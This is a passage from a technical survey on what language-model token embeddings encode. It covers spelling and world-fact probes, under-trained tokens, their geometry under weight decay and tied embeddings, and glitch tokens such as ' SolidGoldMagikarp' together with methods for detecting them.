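Sato and Sasano then trained small GPT-style models on altered text. In one version, every word was a single token, and they replaced each word with its own fixed random string. This changed the spellings but not how the words were used. The probes' scores fell from 61.2% to 50.0%, which is chance. So the embeddings of whole words contain information about letters only because English spelling is related to how words are used. For instance, many adverbs end in "ly", and several words beginning with "gr" are about grasping.

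When tokens can be parts of words, the neighbouring parts provide more clues. Sato and Sasano cut words into pieces of up to three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probes performed at chance for pieces that begin a word but reached 80.3% for later pieces, because English spelling limits which letters can follow the previous piece.

Inconsistent tokenization is probably another reason embeddings encode spelling. GPT-J's tokenizer has one token for "dictionary" after a space, but without the space it splits the word into "d" and "ictionary". A model benefits from treating both versions alike, and encoding their letters would help it do so. Kaushal and Mahowald tested the effect of tokenization with a version of word2vec. Their letter probes scored 63.2 with GPT-J's normal tokenization and 66.0 when they split 5% of the words at random.

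### The case against spelling in embeddings

Hiraoka and Inui (2025) seem to contradict this work in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, concluding that token embeddings do not fully encode letters, particularly after the first. They tested LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B on tokens of at least five letters. For each of the first five letter positions, a three-layer MLP chose among 26 letters using only the embedding. Accuracy on held-out tokens was over 80% for the first letter in every model except Amber, and fell steadily for later letters. Linear probes failed altogether. Yet LLaMA3 spelled 94.4% of the tokens perfectly when prompted with three examples.

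Much of the conflict comes from the questions.

- Knowing which letters a token contains doesn't give their order, as "silent" and "listen" show. Even the letter set is hard to get completely right. If 26 probes were each 84% accurate and made independent errors, all of them would be right for only about 1% of tokens.
- The 2021 probe could use the letters it had already written. After "t-o-k-e" there are few plausible continuations. The 2025 probe for the fifth letter had only the vector.
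- Short tokens are easier, and the 2025 study left them out. In Sato and Sasano's small model, letter-presence accuracy was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more.

All of the studies found more spelling information than chance would predict in the embeddings of ordinary language models, but none found complete spellings. They differ mainly in which of these findings they emphasise.

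Hiraoka and Inui also argue that later layers reconstruct the missing letters. They applied their probes to the residual stream while each model was spelling a token, at the position just before the next letter. Accuracy rose sharply partway through the network, about 45% of the way up in LLaMA3, and was nearly perfect at the end. High accuracy at the end is expected, because the last layers have to determine the letter the model is about to write. The sharp rise shows where in the network the probes can read the letters, but it doesn't show where the letters come from. The layers may have memorised the spelling in their weights and retrieved it using the token's identity, which the embedding provides, or the embedding may contain spelling information that the probes couldn't extract.

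### Testing whether a model uses the letters

Linear probes did work on GPT-J. In *linear encoding of character level information in gpt j*, MW and JB trained one probe for each possible first letter, then predicted the letter whose probe vector had the highest cosine similarity with the token's embedding. The prediction was correct for 98.7% of 46,893 tokens. However, they scored the probes on all tokens, including those used for training, and the 26 probes together had more than twice as many parameters as there were tokens. This is therefore weaker evidence than a held-out score, and it need not conflict with the failure of linear probes in the 2025 study, which tested other models.

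MW and JB went on to test whether GPT-J uses these directions. They changed a token's embedding $e$ along the probe vector $w$ for its first letter,

$$e' = e - k\,\frac{e \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

and asked GPT-J which letter the token begins with. Setting $k = 1$ removes the component along $w$, and $k = 2$ reverses it. Removal had little effect: GPT-J was still right for about 94.5% of tokens, compared with 96.7% for unaltered embeddings. With $k = 2$ it was wrong for 25.2%, and 91% of the wrong answers were another letter of the same token, most often the second. For "hatred" it answered "a", yet it still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike.

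Adding a different letter's probe vector worked better. When all the added vectors had a length of 0.61, GPT-J gave the new letter in 98% of 300 trials. That length is large, since a typical token lies about 1.0 from the centroid. Vectors half as long almost never worked, and vectors twice as long often ruined GPT-J's definitions of the words.

So GPT-J's answers do respond to the first-letter directions. But GPT-J often kept answering correctly after the cosine method had failed, on average until $k$ was about four times as large, so it must have other sources for the first letter. Even when a probe can decode a property, that property may not help the model answer a particular question. Linear probes could also detect whether a token contained a given letter, but when MW and JB asked GPT-J this as a yes-or-no question, it did little better than guessing.

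### Facts about the world

Researchers have used probes, mostly on activations inside the model, to argue that language models contain maps, timelines and representations of feelings. Barenholtz (2026) reran four such analyses in *World Properties without World Models*, using static word vectors in place of the activations. The only input for each name or sentence was the average of its words' vectors, without word order or context.

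Much of the information could still be decoded from the static vectors. For 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, predictions from these vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, where 1 is perfect and 0 matches always predicting the average. With the static vectors, a sentence about pain ranked above a control sentence 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for 25 language models. The vectors were also enough to identify the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories that never named it. The original stories were unavailable, so Barenholtz used stories that another model had written from the same prompt.

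The language models still had clear advantages. They separated pain from intense positive experiences in every case, while static vectors did so only weakly. For places and dates, Barenholtz asked whether the models' advantage lay in sorting items into broad groups or in ordering items within a group. One part of the answer is the share of the variation that lies between groups,

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

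where $\bar y_g$ is the average of group $g$, $n_g$ its size and $\bar y$ the overall average. It is 0.996 for year of death grouped by century, and 0.96 to 0.97 for coordinates grouped by country. A predictor that knows only the country or century can therefore have a nearly perfect $R^2$. To measure the finer ordering, Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both predictions and true values and correlated what remained.

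| Vector for each name | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | $R^2$, year of death | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over words | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of token embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
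| Llama-2-7B, activations at layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

A probe on Llama-2's activations is far better at placing names in the right country or century, but it orders items within those groups poorly. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the probe's predictions for places there were worse than guessing their average position. One would not expect this from a map with consistent coordinates.

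The low correlations understate what the activations contain, though, because an ordinary probe reduces its error most by telling countries apart. When Barenholtz removed everything linearly predictable from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. For dates, a typical error of 95 years would hide most of the order within a century.

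Part of the models' advantage comes from identifying whom or what a name refers to. Static vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles reached 0.79 on both coordinates and 0.80 on year of death, compared with about 0.9 and 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same items. Barenholtz matched each name to the correct article for the static vectors, whereas Llama-2 received only the name.

Probes recover place and time about equally well from GloVe vectors and from the average of Llama-2's own token embeddings. Like GloVe vectors, token embeddings are static, so place and time may be decodable from them simply because words from the same region or period occur in similar texts, just as seasonal patterns in text arrange the months in a circle. The embeddings may still contain more than this, and the layers may still use the information. The result also provides little evidence about single tokens, because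 most of the names span several.

Word co-occurrence explains less of the spelling results. Itzhak and Levy tested their probe on whole words after removing related words from its training data. It spelled 9.9% of the test words correctly from RoBERTa-base's embeddings, but only 1.6% from GloVe's.

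## Under-trained tokens and the mark they leave in the matrix

Months, numbers and common words occur often enough in training for the model to learn their embeddings well. Every large vocabulary also contains under-trained tokens, which occurred rarely or never in training but still have rows in the embedding matrix.

"Under-trained token" describes a token's training history. "Outlier vector" describes an embedding with an unusual length, direction or location, whatever the cause. "Glitch token" describes a model's behaviour on the token. *GlitchPatch* (2026), for example, tests whether a model can repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labels it a glitch token if the model fails any of the three. By that standard, a word that occurred often in training is still a glitch token if the model miscounts its letters.

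### How unused entries get into a vocabulary

Engineers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. A string that appears often in that collection gets its own entry even if it rarely appears in the model's training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to this mismatch.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces some of the odd tokens in StarCoder2, a family of code models, to single documents, which was possible because StarCoder2's tokenizer data is public. One document repeated a long run of Latin filler text to illustrate the maximum length of a Java variable name. Another listed Wordle solutions by dialect and was the source of the token "Ostschwizertütsch".

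GPT-2's tokenizer data is not public, but *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) counted how often the model's tokens occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. Many of the 141 glitch tokens that earlier researchers had listed never occur in 9 billion tokens of this text.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it keeps the shorter entries that it merges into longer ones. In GPT-2, " TheNitrome" is entry 42,089 and the username " TheNitromeFan" is entry 42,090. Once the longer entry exists, the tokenizer produces the shorter one only when something other than "Fan" follows it.

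Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, searched six tokenizers for such leftovers, like " includ" and " delet" in Qwen's vocabulary. For each token they computed

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2},$$

where $F_1$ is how often the token appears in the final tokenized text and $F_2$ is how often a longer token has absorbed it. A low $R$ alone would also catch useful pieces such as "re", so they required the token's neighbours on at least one side to be predictable as well. Between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma-3) of the Latin-script tokens met both conditions.

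The 10% of Gemma-3's tokens with a low $R$ are not necessarily under-trained. They are rare compared with the words they helped to build, but a fragment of a very common word can still appear many times in misspellings. "Asssembly", for instance, splits into "ass" and "sembly". The fragments do seem to hurt performance somewhat. Misspellings of this kind lowered Qwen3-8B's question-answering score by 1.78 points, but the drop was only 0.82 points after Sun and colleagues removed the fragments from the tokenizer without retraining the model.

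Some entries can't occur in valid text. Many tokenizers include all 256 single bytes so that they can encode any character, but UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses 13 of them. The bytes 0xC0 and 0xC1 would begin two-byte codes for characters that already have one-byte codes, and 0xF5 to 0xFF would begin codes beyond the end of Unicode. Engineers also add entries by hand and sometimes misconfigure them. For example, Command R has over 1,400 emoji tokens that its tokenizer never produces.

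### An input row that no text uses

Suppose first that the model has separate input and output matrices. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that enters the first layer at place $i$. Looking up a token copies its row $e_t$ into that vector, so the gradient for the row is the sum over the places where the token occurs:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = \sum_{i\,:\,t_i = t} g_i.$$

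If the token never occurs, the sum is always empty and the gradient is zero. Only weight decay can then change the row. In AdamW, weight decay multiplies every number by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. After $T$ steps, the remaining fraction of the row's length is

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T \approx \exp(-\eta\lambda T).$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unseen row keeps about 5% of its length after 100,000 steps (e^−3). The learning rate usually falls during training, and if it averages half its peak, about 22% remains (e^−1.5). Decay shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, so the row ends up as a smaller copy of its random initial vector, pointing in the same direction.

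Rows for tokens that do occur receive gradients that counteract the decay, so a short row suggests disuse. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) relies on this when it uses a small embedding length as a stand-in for under-training. But how short an unused row becomes depends on how engineers apply the decay. Land and Bartolo found three variants:

- OLMo v1.7 applies decay to the whole embedding matrix, and the rows of its untrained tokens are close to zero.
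- GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to weights used in the current step, which leaves unseen rows low but clearly above zero.
- The first version of OLMo applies no weight decay, so unseen rows keep their starting length. Land and Bartolo had to use the output matrix to find them.

### An output row that is never correct

The output matrix changes at every step, whether or not a token occurs. Let $h$ be the final vector at some position, $u_v$ the output row of token $v$, and $p_v$ the probability the model gives to $v$. The gradient of the usual training loss is

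$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h,$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves the correct token's row towards $h$ and every other row away from it, in proportion to its probability. A token that is never correct only ever moves away. Over many positions its row changes by

$$\Delta u_v = -\eta \sum_i p_v(h_i)\,h_i.$$

Early in training, the model gives all tokens similar probabilities, so this sum is nearly the same for every token that is never correct. Their vectors therefore all move in nearly the same direction, away from the average final vector.

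The shared movement makes unrelated rows similar. If two perpendicular rows of length 1 are each shifted by the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both, their dot product rises from 0 to 9 and their squared lengths from 1 to 10, so their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9. Weight decay strengthens the effect by shrinking the random starting vectors while training renews the shared part. The rows can end up nearly parallel even though the tokens have in common only that they are missing from the training text. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model uses the shared direction to give all of these tokens very low scores at once.

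*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measures rows that exist only to pad a matrix to a convenient size, so no text can use them. In Qwen3.5-9B, the median length of these rows is 0.199 in the input matrix and 0.418 in the output matrix, as expected if both sets started at the same length and only the output rows received gradients. In MiniCPM5-2B, all 478 unused tokens have exactly the same output row. Shared movement during training wouldn't completely erase differences in their starting values, so either the rows started out identical or someone overwrote them.

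### Tied embeddings and the clump in GPT-2

With tied embeddings, each token's row receives gradients from both its input and output roles. A token that never appears in training still receives a gradient from its output role, so its embedding depends entirely on that role.

GPT-2's strange tokens probably cluster because the model learned to give all of them low scores as outputs, which is a serious objection to reading the clusters as input meaning. No training text used these tokens as inputs, so training never adjusted their vectors for how the first layer would process them. The same tokens would probably be arranged differently in a model like GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but, unlike GPT-2, has separate input and output matrices.

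One such cluster, already visible in GPT-2 small's weights in 2021, contains many fragments of web code. Its tokens have short embeddings of almost equal length, with similar, fairly low values on coordinate 138. Some of them come from web pages about the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. A likely explanation is that the text used to build the vocabulary contained many such pages and GPT-2's training text did not.

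The clump also helps explain why embedding length and coordinate 138 disagree as measures of token frequency in GPT-2. Its tokens have short embeddings, like common tokens, but low values on coordinate 138, like rare ones. Some rare tokens, however, have long embeddings. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" has one of the 20 longest embeddings in the table and one of the five lowest values on coordinate 138. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* also reports that many GPT-2 tokens with long output vectors are rare.

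Part of the confusion comes from the learned gain that GPT-2 applies just before the unembedding matrix, which makes a token's effective output row differ from its embedding. The lengths of these two vectors are correlated for most tokens, but not for rare ones. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether a token is under-trained in GPT-2, and a test for tied models needs to use direction.

### Land and Bartolo's survey

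Land and Bartolo used these two effects to search automatically for under-trained tokens in models released up to early 2024. Most of those models are now out of date, but the survey is still the clearest demonstration that the method works.

They first set aside tokens that their test couldn't handle, namely incomplete pieces of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces. To find the latter, they converted each token to text, tokenized the text again and checked whether the same token came back. They then ranked the remaining tokens. For models with separate matrices the indicator was the length of the input row, with the shortest first. For tied models it was the cosine distance

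$$1 - \cos(u_v, u_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the average row of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved entries. Because all rows may share a common component, they also tried subtracting the centroid or removing the first principal component. Neither gave consistently better results. In GPT-2 Medium, every version led to the same count of 49.

In the last step, Land and Bartolo tested the top 2% of the ranking with three prompts that each made the token the obvious continuation. One repeated the token many times, one showed a device that copies its input, and one asked what the token means in a format where each answer starts with the phrase in question. They counted a token as confirmed as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% in all three.

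OLMo v1.7's training data is public, so the method's indicators can be compared with actual token counts. All of them correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in the first pass through the data, across ten orders of magnitude. In the test, OLMo failed to produce 175 of the 993 top-ranked tokens and 191 of all 49,575 eligible tokens, so the ranking missed only 16. A token in the top 2% was over 500 times as likely to fail as one outside it. However, OLMo could produce the other 82% of the top-ranked tokens, so a high rank is far from proof that a token causes problems.

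The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The table shows some of the counts, with percentages calculated from them.

| Model | Source of tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 175 / 993 | 0.35% |
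| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 800 / 5,117 | 0.3% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo are the most informative pair to compare. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the Pile, the same text they used to train the model. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has over 17 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-J has three times as many as GPT-2 XL, probably for the same reason. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

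The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The count therefore depends both on training history and on how well the model can copy an unfamiliar token. The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because 83% of the candidates failed and more tokens just below the 2% cutoff would presumably have failed too.

Land and Bartolo acknowledge that the ranking and the test sometimes disagree. The start-of-text token in AI21's Jamba model had clearly occurred in training, but the model gave it a probability of at most about one in 100 million. Such a token appears only as input, so training does not teach the model to produce it. Researchers also have to pick the reference tokens for a tied model by hand, and the survey covers only tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding.

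### Measurements on recent models

Zhang and colleagues used the length indicator on four newer models, all with separate matrices, to find out how much training the single-byte tokens had received. They used padding rows or reserved tokens as the never-trained baseline.

| Model | Median length, never-trained rows | Median length, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
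| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |

The padding rows in Qwen3.8-27B look like untouched random vectors. Random vectors with 5,120 coordinates all have nearly the same length, and the 99th percentile should be about 2.3% above the median, or 0.233. That is the value Zhang and colleagues measured. (In MiniCPM5-2B someone appears to have set the unused input rows to zero.)

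UTF-8 uses the bytes from 0x80 upwards only as parts of multi-byte characters, and 13 of them can never occur in valid text. In all four models, the embeddings of these 13 bytes were far shorter than those of ordinary tokens, while the length for every other byte in the range was well above the baseline. Three of those other bytes never occurred in the 540 megabytes of public text that Zhang and colleagues had collected for comparison, so the embeddings were evidence that the models had been trained on bytes missing from that sample.

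Length is much less useful for estimating how often a token occurred. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rises from 0.78 for tokens that occur about once in 180 million to 1.11 for those that occur about once in 5,600, then falls slightly for the most common. In Qwen3.5-9B, the fall begins at lower frequencies and is steeper, so a moderately short row can belong to a rare token or a very common one. Estimating byte frequencies from length in that model gave results about 50 times too low. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate was within a factor of four of the one from the text sample, though the text-sample estimate depends on guesses about the mix of training data.

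The curve also starts at too high a frequency to cover most under-trained tokens. Qwen3, an earlier generation, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. At that scale, a token that makes up one in 180 million would occur 200,000 times, so the curve doesn't show how length changes between zero and 200,000 occurrences.

Changing the tokenizer may prevent some of these tokens. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) trained two billion-parameter models with tied embeddings, whose vocabularies shared their first 180,000 entries. One model filled the last 20,000 with more word pieces, the other with frequent phrases such as "in the morning". To look for under-trained tokens, they added dummy tokens that never occurred in training, averaged their embeddings, and took up to 400 of the nearest tokens. Far fewer of these came from the last 20,000 entries in the model with phrases than in the other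 model. But they took the same number of tokens from each model, so if fewer came from the last 20,000 entries, more came from the shared part. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the total number of under-trained tokens fell. They also didn't test how the models behave on these tokens.

These marks show roughly how much training a token received, not what it stands for. The 13 impossible bytes and a forgotten username can have the same mark. A long row isn't evidence of useful meaning either. In Amharic text, 45% of the tokens that Qwen3.8's tokenizer produces are bytes from 0x80 upwards. Their rows are as long as those of well-trained tokens, but most of their training probably came from other scripts, especially rare Chinese characters, so the length doesn't indicate how much the model learned about Amharic.

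## Glitch tokens and their link to unusual vectors

A model's weights can show that a token received little training, but identifying a glitch token requires running the model, and the label always refers to a particular model and test. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which the model must repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. If the model fails any of the three tasks, the token counts as a glitch token. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the model must fail to repeat the token under three different prompts. Neither definition refers to the token's vector, so whether glitch tokens have unusual vectors has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on the definition.

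### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins first came across these tokens through their vectors in January 2023, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. They ran k-means on the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share a vocabulary, and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. Most clusters made sense, but the nearest token often had nothing to do with the rest of its cluster. The same few strings turned up in run after run, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (an internet username), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

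In GPT-2 small and GPT-J, the glitch tokens were among those closest to the centroid of the embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, incorrectly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings, which would put them closest to the origin. The whole cloud of embeddings lies to one side of the origin, so the centroid and the origin are different points. In GPT-J, they are 1.72 apart. The average token is 1.00 from the centroid, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 from it.

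This position explains why the tokens seemed to be near everything. Let $m$ be the centroid and $c$ the centre of a cluster at distance $\rho$ from it. If every member $e$ of the cluster is at distance 1 from $m$, the average squared distance between the members and their own centre is

$$\overline{\lVert e - c\rVert^2} = \overline{\lVert e - m\rVert^2} - \lVert c - m\rVert^2 = 1 - \rho^2.$$

A token at $m$ has a squared distance of $\rho^2$ from $c$. Whenever $\rho$ is below about 0.71, the token is closer to $c$ than a typical member of the cluster is, even though it is unrelated to the cluster. A reader told Rumbelow and Watkins that this is a case of hubness, the tendency in high dimensions for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

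Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the behaviour when they asked ChatGPT what the strings meant. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It repeated the great majority, but responded to the strange ones with evasions ("I can't hear you"), insults, unrelated words and long misspellings. Further checks with ChatGPT left 374 tokens, of which they called 133 truly weird and 241 merely confused. The merely confused tokens were mostly word fragments that a model tends to complete, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

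Some of the odd answers were consistent across models. When a reader asked text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp", it gave "disperse", "allocate" and "circulate", which are close in meaning to ChatGPT's "distribute". It gave cryptocurrency terms for "gmaxwell", the username of someone involved with Bitcoin. So the GPT-3 models had learned something about at least one of the listed tokens.

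### What the centroid does not explain

Rumbelow and Watkins observed the strangest behaviour in GPT-3 models and ChatGPT, whose embeddings OpenAI had not published, but they measured token positions in GPT-2 and GPT-J. A token's position in one model is weak evidence of its position in another, even if both use the same vocabulary. The token " petertodd" became notorious because GPT-3 responded to it by spelling out a sentence about a world of madness, but the evidence that it lies near a centroid comes from GPT-J. *GlitchPatch* cites later online reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, whose embeddings outsiders can't inspect either.

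In the open models, a token's position in embedding space doesn't match well with how the model handles it. In GPT-2 XL, the strange tokens tend to lie as far from the centroid as possible, while the closest tokens are common ones like " It" and " That". Rumbelow and Watkins gave three models prompts containing three examples of a string being repeated, followed by one of 85 strange tokens. The table compares the results with those for 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings.

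| Model | Strange tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense repeated | Typical position of strange tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% | near the centroid |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% | far from the centroid |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% | near the centroid |

All three models can copy nonsense, so the tokens' lack of meaning doesn't explain the failures. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that tokens closer to the centroid are harder to repeat, because GPT-2 XL, where the strange tokens' vectors lie far from the centroid, did best. Three models are too few to test this, and GPT-2 XL still failed on about half of the strange tokens. The results fit better with the idea that a token is hard to repeat when its vector is in an unusual position, whether near the centroid or far from it. We would also expect unusual positions if training barely adjusted the vectors for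 use as inputs.

### Tokens that can never come first

A geometric argument gives one way in which a token's position could make it unsayable. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains all of them and has no dents. Suppose that the output row $u_0$ of some token lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' rows. It is then a weighted average of them,

$$u_0 = \sum_{i \ge 1} a_i u_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i \ge 1} a_i = 1.$$

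For any final vector $h$, the token's score is

$$h \cdot u_0 = \sum_{i \ge 1} a_i\,(h \cdot u_i) \le \max_{i \ge 1}\, h \cdot u_i,$$

because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. The two sides are equal only if all the tokens with positive weight have exactly the same score. Some other token therefore always scores at least as high, whatever the layers compute. A model that always picks the top score will never write this token, barring an exact tie, though one that samples from its probabilities still might.

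To find such tokens in GPT-J, one experiment drew 3 million random directions and recorded which token embedding scored highest on each. 510 tokens never scored highest, though each would have done so about 60 times if all were equally likely. These 510 included 85 of the 133 truly weird tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a control that replaced the embeddings with random vectors, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

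The overlap is striking, but the experiment used the wrong matrix. The argument concerns the unembedding matrix, which produces the scores. GPT-J has a separate input embedding matrix, and the experiment scored the directions against that one, which has no direct effect on which tokens the model can write. The problem is visible in the results, where 72 of the first 93 vocabulary entries, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, never won either, even though GPT-J has no trouble writing them.

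A token near the centroid isn't necessarily inside the hull either. If 50,257 random points lie at distance 1 from their centre in 4,096 dimensions, the farthest of them along any one direction typically reaches only about 0.066 from the centre in that direction. " SolidGoldMagikarp", at 0.063, is almost as far out along its own direction. Real embeddings aren't random, so the token could be inside or outside the hull. Linear programming could settle this by checking, for each token, whether suitable weights $a_i$ exist.

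GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the argument applies directly to its embedding table, but it fails for at least one strange token. In GPT-2 XL, "rawdownload" is the token farthest from the centroid. The farthest point is always a corner of the hull, so some final vector gives this token the top score.

Even where the argument holds, it could explain only part of the behaviour. A model that can't write " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one token could still write it in pieces, as it does with any string that has no token of its own. An answer like "distribute" suggests the model failed to recognise the token in its input.

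### Made-up embeddings

Researchers can also study unusual positions directly, by inputting a vector from a position where no token lies and observing the model's output. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) did this with GPT-J. He picked random points at set distances from the centroid, inserted each in place of a token's embedding and had the model complete "A typical definition of … is". He tested 100 points at each of 112 distances, from 0.018 to about 22,000.

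At the centroid, GPT-J defined the made-up token as a person who is not a member of a group. Up to a distance of about 1 from the centroid, where the real tokens are, most definitions were about membership of groups, with some about power and states of being. Between about 2 and 200, many definitions described small, round, flat or pointed objects, and beyond 500 they returned to groups of people. The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the range of real tokens. When mwatkins moved a real token's embedding far enough in any random direction, its definition also became one of these stock phrases.

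He saw the layers of definitions as a possible crude ontology and asked readers for explanations. One reader, Joseph Miller, replied that he had overlooked normalisation. Some arithmetic shows how much this could explain. A random step of length $r$ from the centroid $m$ is nearly at right angles to it, so the resulting vector makes an angle of about

$$\arctan\frac{r}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

with the centroid. For GPT-J, with $\lVert m\rVert = 1.72$, the angle is 3° at a distance of 0.1, 30° at 1, 80° at 10 and 89.8° at 500. The first layer receives only the direction, so all vectors very close to the centroid look nearly the same to it, and uniform answers are what one would expect. Beyond a distance of a few hundred, going farther out along the same line hardly changes the direction at all.

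A vector's length still matters despite normalisation, because the unnormalised vector stays in the residual stream. Each layer adds an output whose size doesn't grow with that vector's length. At a distance of 22,000, these additions would barely alter the vector, so the model would have great difficulty processing it further.

Miller offered his explanation as a guess and didn't test it. mwatkins came to doubt it when he found that GPT-J defines an empty pair of quotation marks as "A person who is a member of a group". This suggests that GPT-J may instead define things in terms of groups by default when the quoted item has no content. The themes also depend on the prompt. When mwatkins asked what the word means "according to the dictionary", about 90% of the answers at a distance of 0.1 were "to be" or "to become".

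Given the same prompt, GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a person outside the dominant culture, and defined other glitch tokens similarly. mwatkins took this as a sign that some of these tokens also lie at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid. That may be true, but a model that defaults to the same phrase for an empty string could also do so for any vector it can't interpret, wherever that vector lies.

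The geometry was also simpler than he had thought. He had described GPT-J's tokens as lying where two spherical shells meet, one around the origin with a radius of 2 and one around the centroid with a radius of 1. Readers pointed out that any round, high-dimensional cloud centred away from the origin gives this impression. The centroid is 1.72 from the origin. If tokens lie 1 from the centroid, in directions nearly at right angles to the line between the centroid and the origin, then by Pythagoras' theorem their distance from the origin is about √(1.72² + 1²) = 1.99.

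### Detection by clusters and by uncertainty

Testing every token in a large vocabulary used to take a long time, so researchers looked for shortcuts. Li and colleagues had tested seven models with three tokenizers, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found 7,895 glitch tokens. When they plotted Llama 2's embeddings in two dimensions, many of the glitch tokens were close together. They based a search method on this, called GlitchHunter:

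1. It links each token to its nearest neighbours in the embedding table and divides the resulting graph into clusters.
2. It tests the clusters for glitch tokens and discards those that don't appear to contain any.
3. It builds a new graph from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until nothing changes.

On eight open models, GlitchHunter needed 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search. Li and colleagues report a precision of up to 99.4% but an average recall of 63.2%, which means it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens on average. Clusters therefore help to locate glitch tokens, but many glitch tokens lie outside the clusters that such a search can find.

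Wu and colleagues wanted a method that didn't depend on a known pattern in the embeddings. GlitchMiner asks the model to repeat a token and measures how uncertain it is about the next token, using the entropy

$$H(t) = -\sum_v P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t),$$

where $P(v \mid t)$ is the probability it gives to token $v$. The entropy is zero if the model is certain and largest if all tokens are equally likely. To avoid computing it for the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner starts at one token $t_0$ and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours from the gradient,

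$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0) \cdot (e_t - e_{t_0}).$$

It then tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy.

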